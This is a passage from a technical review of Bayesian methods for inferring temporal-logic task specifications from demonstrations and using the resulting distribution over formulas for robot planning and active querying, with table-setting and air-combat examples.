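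The prior first draws a template and then the number of clauses, with a probability that falls by a fixed factor for each additional clause (the decay rate is 0.7). It therefore favours fewer clauses, whereas Shah and colleagues' prior favours including each global or completion clause by four to one. The user can also give more weight to propositions that would make a better explanation, but all propositions had equal weight in the experiments, so this part of the prior made no difference.

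### Error rates instead of a failure score

The likelihood has two error rates, α for the set that should satisfy the formula and β for the set that should not:

- a trace from the first set scores 1 − α if it satisfies the formula and α if it doesn't
- a trace from the second set scores 1 − β if it breaks the formula and β if it doesn't

Kim and colleagues set both rates to 0.01. Each misclassified trace then divides a formula's likelihood by 0.99/0.01 = 99, regardless of the formula's length or whether the trace was labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Only the number of misclassified traces affects the likelihood, so a formula with three fewer than another has a likelihood 99³ times as high.

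This avoids the main difficulty with the fixed failure score ε, which cancels more or fewer successes depending on the length of the formula and the size of the task. BayesLTL also does not reward additional clauses. Kim and colleagues give the example of adding "eventually, the earth is round" to a correct explanation. Because the clause is always true, it corrects no mistakes, and the prior makes the longer formula less probable. Under Shah and colleagues' complexity-based likelihood, the same clause would double the formula's score for each acceptable execution, which multiplies it by 65,536 over 16 successful missions.

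An error rate α of 0.01 means that one trace in a hundred from the first set breaks the true formula. If α and β are equal, their value doesn't have to be accurate, because any value below one half ranks formulas in the same order by likelihood. The value only changes how strongly the evidence counts relative to the prior.

The drawback is that BayesLTL depends on the unacceptable executions. Without them, a formula that everything satisfies would make no mistakes, and the prior would favour it for being short. The complexity-based likelihood is meant for the case where there are no unacceptable executions. When there are some, there is much less reason to reward every additional clause. Shah and colleagues could have tested this by running their method on the air-combat data with the complexity-independent likelihood, but they report no such comparison.

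### Search and benchmark results

Like the other method, BayesLTL samples formulas by Metropolis-Hastings, but with its own moves. In 80% of steps, it proposes adding a random clause from the current template or removing an existing one. In the other 20%, it proposes a new formula drawn from the prior, which is the only way to change template. These restarts help the chain leave a poor region, although the new formula has to be reasonably good straight away to be accepted. Kim and colleagues ran 2,000 steps and discarded the first 300.

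The model's evaluation used six standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and scheduling satellites, each in three sizes with 11 to 55 propositions. Each of the 18 combinations had 20 random target formulas. For each formula, a planner produced 20 plans that satisfied it and 20 that violated it. Accuracy was the share of these 40 plans that the inferred formulas classified correctly.

BayesLTL's average accuracy was between 0.94 and 1.00 in every combination, and it took less than five seconds. The formulas it returned almost always included the target. A random search that checked 2,000 formulas and kept the best reached an accuracy between 0.83 and 0.99, and did slightly better than BayesLTL in one combination (0.97 against 0.94). BayesLTL had a clearer advantage in the number of good explanations it returned, which averaged between 3 and 115, whereas the random search seldom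 found more than two.

The third competitor, which Neider and Gavran published in 2018, encodes the search as a logic problem for a solver and returns one formula of minimal length that classifies every trace correctly. It exceeded the five-minute limit in 202 of the 360 tests. Its task was harder, though, because it builds arbitrary LTL formulas, while BayesLTL searched only the seven templates that had generated the targets. More recent tools have made the exact approach faster. Raha and Roy's *Scarlet*, for example, enumerates formulas efficiently by restricting them to standard shapes. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem to systems that behave randomly, which ordinary LTL formulas cannot describe correctly.

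To test robustness, Kim and colleagues swapped some of the plans between the two sets, so that some labels were wrong. With 25% of the plans in the wrong set, the inferred formulas still classified over 90% of the original plans correctly on average. Performance fell sharply once more than 40% were in the wrong set, and at 50% the labels would carry no information. The solver-based method found no formula in any of the noisy tests, because none fitted every trace.

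Inference with an error rate of 0.01 still worked when 25% of the labels were wrong, because the swapped labels counted against every candidate formula. The target formula misclassified about ten of the 40 swapped plans, but most other candidates misclassified more. A method that learns only from good examples lacks this protection, because dropping the clause that caused a mistake always removes the mistake.

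### Ten explanations for the same verdicts

Kim and colleagues also applied BayesLTL to 24 air-combat exercises from the same simulator, which an expert had divided into 16 that achieved air superiority and eight that didn't. The numbers match the journal study, so these are probably the same missions, although the vocabulary here had 15 propositions. Within a second, the model returned ten different formulas, each with an accuracy of 0.96, or 23 missions out of 24. Two of them were:

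- friendly losses always stay below 25%, and no strike aircraft is ever shot
- friendly losses stay below 25% until the strike aircraft release their weapons

The journal study's much longer formula for air superiority, which includes requirements on enemy losses, flight phases and order, also made one mistake on the missions it was fitted to. If the missions are the same, the extra clauses did not improve the fit. All three scores come from the data used for fitting, so they don't measure how the formulas would perform on a new mission. After talking to the expert, Kim and colleagues concluded that a perfect formula would have to mix templates, which BayesLTL doesn't allow.

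The two short formulas match the expert's 24 verdicts equally often, but they are different rules. If the strike aircraft release their weapons safely and the friendly side then loses a third of its aircraft on the way home, the mission satisfies the second formula and violates the first. The verdicts give no reason to prefer either, and someone planning the next mission would need to know which the commander had in mind.

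## Planning and asking questions with a distribution over formulas

A robot that has inferred several candidate formulas can plan an execution that is likely to be acceptable whichever formula is right, or it can act to help find out which one is right. Shah, Li and Shah developed the planning method in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications*. Ankit Shah, Samir Wadhwania and Julie Shah then used the same method in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* to choose questions for a teacher.

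### From formulas to rewards

The planner starts from the posterior, a finite list of formulas with probabilities, and tracks what each formula still requires. It does this by progression, which takes a formula and the current truth values and returns the formula that the rest of the execution must satisfy. For example, once the plate is down, "plate before bowl" is no longer part of what remains to be satisfied.

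Progressing a formula through every possible sequence of truth values gives an automaton, a graph in which each node is a set of remaining requirements. Each formula eventually reaches a node where it is satisfied, violated, or left with only prohibitions. The planner treats a formula with only prohibitions left as satisfied.

The earlier example with a fork, a bowl and a plate shows how this works with two formulas. The "plate-first" formula has probability 0.3, and the "bowl-only" formula, which doesn't mention the plate, has probability 0.7. The planner tracks both at once:

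| What has happened | Plate-first still requires | Bowl-only still requires | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | plate, then bowl, no fork | bowl, no fork | none yet |
| Plate | bowl, no fork | bowl, no fork | none yet |
| Plate, then bowl | no fork | no fork | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 |
| Bowl without plate | broken | no fork | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| Fork | broken | broken | −0.3 − 0.7 = −1 |

The separate automata have four and three nodes, which would allow 12 combinations, but only these five can occur. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of formulas in the worst case, but in practice the formulas in a posterior overlap a lot and many combinations are impossible.

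The planner then pairs each combination with each state of the task, such as which pieces are on the table. After every action, the labelling function returns the new truth values, which determine the next node for each formula. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, because the nodes record the part of the history that matters. Passing through the same table states in a different order can now earn a different reward.

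Standard reinforcement learning can solve this problem. Shah and colleagues used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how valuable each action is in each state. Since the formulas progress in a fixed way, the robot can work out from one placement of a plate what the same placement would have done at every other node of the automaton. It learned faster and more consistently when it used each placement to update its estimates for all the nodes.

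### Four ways to satisfy several formulas

An execution either satisfies a single formula or breaks it, but there are several reasonable ways to define success for a whole distribution. Let sᵢ be 1 if an execution satisfies formula i and −1 if it breaks it, and let Pᵢ be the formula's probability. The planning paper defines four criteria, each of which the robot tries to maximise:

- Most likely: sᵢ for the single most probable formula.
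- Maximum coverage: Σ sᵢ, which counts every formula equally.
- Minimum regret: Σ Pᵢsᵢ, which weights each formula by its probability.
- Chance constrained: the same weighted sum, but only over the most probable formulas, added in descending order until their total probability reaches at least 1 − δ. The user chooses the risk level δ.

Suppose that three formulas all require a plate, a fork and a glass, but differ about the order. The "sequence" formula, with probability 0.5, requires the fork, then the glass, then the plate. "Plate before fork" has probability 0.3 and "plate before glass" has probability 0.2. The criteria score three possible executions as follows:

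| Execution | Formulas satisfied | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret | Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, glass, plate | sequence | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Glass, plate, fork | plate before fork | −1 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Plate, fork, glass | plate before fork, plate before glass | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |

A robot that follows the most likely formula puts the plate down last, and a robot that satisfies as many formulas as possible puts it down first. The minimum-regret criterion rates both choices equally, because each has a 50% chance of being right. With δ = 0.3, the chance-constrained robot ignores "plate before glass" and puts the plate down last.

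Maximum coverage can perform badly on a posterior. In one of the planning paper's examples, it satisfies two formulas whose probabilities add up to 0.2 and breaks a third whose probability is 0.8. It also counts a rule twice if the posterior contains two equivalent versions of it. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage for formulas that come from different experts, where each formula acts as a vote, and minimum regret for formulas inferred from demonstrations. Minimum regret maximises the probability that the execution is acceptable, since the reward is twice that probability minus one.

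Direct conflicts like the one in the table should be uncommon after inference from demonstrations. If all the demonstrations satisfy all the remaining formulas, a robot can satisfy every formula by copying one of the demonstrations. The criteria then differ mainly in how cautious they make the robot. A robot that plans with only the most likely formula may do anything that formula allows, while a minimum-regret robot keeps to executions that satisfy nearly every formula.

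### Robot trials at the dinner table

For a test on a real task, Shah and colleagues used the posterior inferred from 30 of the human table-setting demonstrations because it was the most uncertain. It contained 25 formulas, with an average similarity of 85% to the true formula, which was only the fourth most probable.

The robot learned in simulation, where each attempt to place a piece succeeded 80% of the time. With all 25 formulas, the automaton had 3,025 states. Combined with the 256 possible sets of placed pieces, these gave 774,400 states in total. Shah and colleagues then ran each learned policy 20 times on a UR-10 robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation. They counted an execution as a violation if it broke the required order of dinner plate, then small plate, then bowl. The eight pieces can be placed in 6,720 orders that follow this rule.

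| Criterion | Formulas used | Automaton states | Violations on the robot (of 20) | Violations in simulation (of 20,000) | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the true ordering constraints, so the robot that followed it failed about half the time. Adding two more formulas removed nearly all of these failures. Using all 25 formulas reduced failures slightly further, but the robot then used fewer than half as many different orders. Shah and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between creativity, risk and computation.

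The run with three formulas excluded the true formula, which ranked fourth, but the robot still succeeded in 19,987 of 20,000 executions. A robot can therefore follow the complete rules even if no single formula it uses contains them all, as long as the formulas together include every constraint and the robot can satisfy them together.

The posterior is hard to explain. Under the complexity-based likelihood, 30 demonstrations that all respect an ordering constraint are 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as likely under a formula that includes the constraint as under the same formula without it. The prior's penalty for including it is tiny by comparison, so a formula without the constraint should not have had the highest posterior probability. Either some demonstrations broke the stacking order, which the paper doesn't mention, or the sampler had not converged. If it had not converged, planning with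 several formulas made up for some of the sampler's errors.

### Choosing an execution for the teacher to judge

The minimum-regret robot may place a plate that the task doesn't need. More demonstrations won't necessarily correct this, because a teacher who always places the plate never shows that it is optional. In interactive training, the robot performs the task itself, and the teacher says whether that execution was acceptable.

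The robot chooses an execution whose acceptability it finds hardest to predict. The predicted probability that an execution is acceptable is the total probability of the formulas it satisfies:

P(acceptable) = (1 + R) / 2

where R is the minimum-regret reward. The most uncertain execution has a probability near 50%, so the robot looks for the final automaton node with R closest to zero. It then gives this node a reward of 1, the nodes on the way to it a reward of 0 and all others −1, and plans a route as before.

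In the example with the fork, bowl and plate, the probability of acceptance is 100% for the plate followed by the bowl, 70% for the bowl alone and 0% for anything with a fork. The robot therefore places only the bowl. The program adds this execution to the demonstrations, labelled with the teacher's verdict, and recomputes the posterior using one score for acceptable executions and another for unacceptable ones. The plate-first formula receives the failure score if the teacher accepts the bowl alone, and the bowl-only formula receives it if the teacher rejects the bowl alone.

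With a failure score of 2⁻¹², either answer makes one formula more than 99.9% probable, whereas two more demonstrations of "plate, then bowl" would raise the probability of the plate-first formula to only 63%.

If the teacher never makes a mistake, choosing the execution with probability closest to 50% also maximizes the expected information gain. Each formula then fully determines the answer, so the expected information from a question equals the uncertainty about the answer, which is greatest at 50%. In the earlier example with three formulas, "fork, glass, plate" has a probability of exactly 50%, so it is an ideal question but a poor final plan.

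### Results against further demonstrations

Shah and colleagues compared three ways of training a simulated robot in a version of the navigation task with up to five waypoints and five threats. All three began with two demonstrations. The robot then asked about its most uncertain execution ("Active"), asked about random executions ("Random"), or received more demonstrations ("Batch"). The number of additional executions ranged from one to six, with 200 runs for each number and a new true formula for every run.

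Active training produced posteriors closer to the true formula than either alternative, and its advantage grew with the number of executions. The Batch posterior, which came from further demonstrations, was about as concentrated as the Active posterior but more often concentrated on the wrong formulas. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations may have caused this by favouring formulas with too many constraints.

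The true formulas in this experiment were drawn from the method's own priors, so they all fit the templates. If the likelihood had also described the demonstrations correctly, exact Bayesian inference would have given accurate probabilities on average. The overconfidence must therefore come from the likelihood or the sampler. The clause-counting likelihood is a likely cause, because under it a single demonstration can count as strong evidence for a fixed order.

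In a study from the same paper, people taught a robot to lay a table with five pieces. Fifteen participants gave demonstrations in person, and 12 controlled the robot remotely because of the pandemic. Each participant gave two demonstrations and judged three of the robot's questions, and the robot then performed the task three times. In the first task, every piece had to be on the table, and the dinner plate, small plate and bowl had a fixed order. In the second, the plate and bowl were required, the knife and fork were optional, and the small plate was forbidden.

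| Task | Participants | Most probable formula correct | One clause wrong | More than one clause wrong | Median similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five pieces | 21 | 14 | 4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Optional and forbidden pieces | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.78 |

None of the 81 final executions produced an incorrect table, although the most probable formula was wrong for 11 of the 27 participants. This fits the earlier trials, in which planning with several formulas hid errors in individual ones. But the test did not penalise unnecessary caution, so a robot that wrongly treated the fork as compulsory would still have passed the second task. The study also had no group that gave five demonstrations instead of two demonstrations and three verdicts, so only the simulation supports the claim that questions are better than further demonstrations.

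Questions also have a drawback that demonstrations don't, because a robot that seeks 50% uncertainty should expect to do the task wrong about half the time. These mistakes are harmless when the robot is handling a bowl, but Sobti and colleagues think the approach requires that bad examples be safe to perform.

### Changing the layout to test an ordering

Sobti and colleagues leave the performing to the person and change the environment instead. Their method assumes that people take short routes, so it places the goals where the shortest route would contradict the orderings the program currently believes. Trying every layout would be too slow, since even their simple screen with six regions allows about 53 billion. They therefore choose an order first and build a layout around it:

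1. Use random layouts until the program is reasonably sure which regions are goals and which are obstacles.
2. Rank the pairwise orderings by their support in the posterior.
3. Starting with the best supported, reverse one ordering after another until a reversal would contradict those already made, or until a random draw ends the process.
4. Pick a random sequence of goals that respects the reversals.
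5. Place the obstacles, the starting point and the last goal at random, and find the shortest permitted path between start and finish.
6. Put the other goals along this path in the chosen sequence, with some random variation.

In one example, the program had inferred that red came before blue, so it laid out a path that passed green, then blue, then red. The participant still visited red before blue. With a fixed layout, that order might have reflected a convenient route, but here the participant went out of the way to keep it.

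These layouts worked best in the study with 20 students, but the update does not make full use of them because it still applies Shah and colleagues' likelihood. That likelihood depends only on the trace, so a long detour counts as no stronger evidence than a convenient route. The update could extract more information from the same demonstration if the likelihood included the shortest-path model.

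The method would also have limited effect on habits unrelated to distance. Someone might put the fork down before the spoon even if the spoon were closer. In that case, the robot would do better to put the spoon down first and ask.

### Recent research on sets of candidate rules

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, also have a teacher judge executions, but keep a set of possible formulas without probabilities. Their program lists every formula up to a given size that agrees with the labels so far and adopts one of the smallest as its hypothesis. It then takes a rival formula and searches for a trace that satisfies only one of the two. The teacher's label for that trace rules out at least one formula. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent, and the program discards the rival without asking the teacher.

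In tests with a simulated teacher, the program identified all 36 target formulas when it compared its hypothesis with every remaining rival. After ten initial labels, it needed an average of 6.2 more queries when any trace was possible, and 2.5 when an environment limited the traces. Correct hints from the teacher, for example that an event was missing or in the wrong order, reduced the number of queries by up to 16%.

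This program can learn rules that Shah and colleagues' templates exclude, such as "after every pickup, deliver before picking up anything else". But its target formulas had a size of at most seven, counting each operator and each proposition (negated or not) as one. By the same count, the true table formula has a size of 38 even without its conditions: 2 for the wrist clause, 16 for the eight placements, 9 for the three orderings and 11 for the "and"s that join the 12 clauses. One wrong label also makes the program permanently remove the true formula from the set, whereas the failure score only lowers that formula's probability.

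Instructions in ordinary language can also produce several candidate formulas. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes a translator that samples several answers from a language model at each step to reach a target success rate set by the user. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) presents a method that returns a set of formulas when an instruction has more than one reading. Maximum coverage could in principle apply to such a set, since it doesn't need probabilities.

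Other recent planners use probabilities for different unknowns. Taheri and Aksaray (2025), in *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, assume the robot knows the rule "first region 1, then region 2" but not exactly where the regions are. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the robot also knows the formula but is uncertain about the effects of its actions. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) handles unreliable observations by assigning a probability to each stage the task may have reached. Its expected reward resembles minimum regret, but the probabilities concern progress through one set of rules rather than which rules are right.

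### When the right rule has no weight

All four planning criteria depend on the formulas in the posterior. If none of them contains the rule about keeping the wrists clear of the centrepiece, an execution that breaks the rule earns the same reward as one that follows it. The robot would predict a 100% chance of acceptance for both, so it would have no reason to ask. The rule could be absent because a proposition is missing, a slip removed the clause, or the sampler never visited the right formulas.

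A minimum-regret robot can follow a rule that no candidate formula expresses. Suppose that the plate and the fork must both be placed before the glass, but can go in either order themselves. None of the three priors can express this rule. After ten varied demonstrations with the forests prior, "plate before glass" and "fork before glass" would each have a probability of about 50%, and the robot would satisfy both.

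Asking a question would then make things worse. The execution "plate, glass, fork" satisfies only "plate before glass", so its predicted acceptance is 50%, and the robot would choose to ask about it. The teacher correctly rejects it. "Plate before glass" receives the failure score, and "fork before glass" becomes almost certain. The robot now has no reason to put the plate down before the glass. If it puts the glass down before the plate and the teacher rejects that too, both formulas have one failure, and the probabilities return to about 50% each.

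Overconfidence affects the two ways of seeking evidence differently. If the posterior gives "fork before spoon" a probability close to 100%, the robot predicts that the teacher will almost certainly reject a table where the spoon came first. The interactive method selects executions whose outcome is uncertain, so it would never test this one. Sobti and colleagues' method tests the best-supported orderings first, so it would test "fork before spoon" early if the layout could influence the person's behaviour.

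A check that doesn't depend on the posterior is safer. Roy and Huang's program ends by querying the teacher on fresh traces drawn at random from a chosen distribution. If the final formula agrees with the teacher on all P traces, then with confidence 1 − δ its error rate on that distribution is at most ln(1/δ)/P, where δ here is the permitted chance of a misleading result. Establishing an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires agreement on 60 traces.

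For the dinner table, the traces could be random orders of all eight pieces. One in six would have the plates and bowl in the correct order, and the formula with "fork before spoon" would wrongly reject half of those. Its labels would differ from the teacher's on one trace in 12, so it would have about a 0.5% chance of passing all 60 tests.
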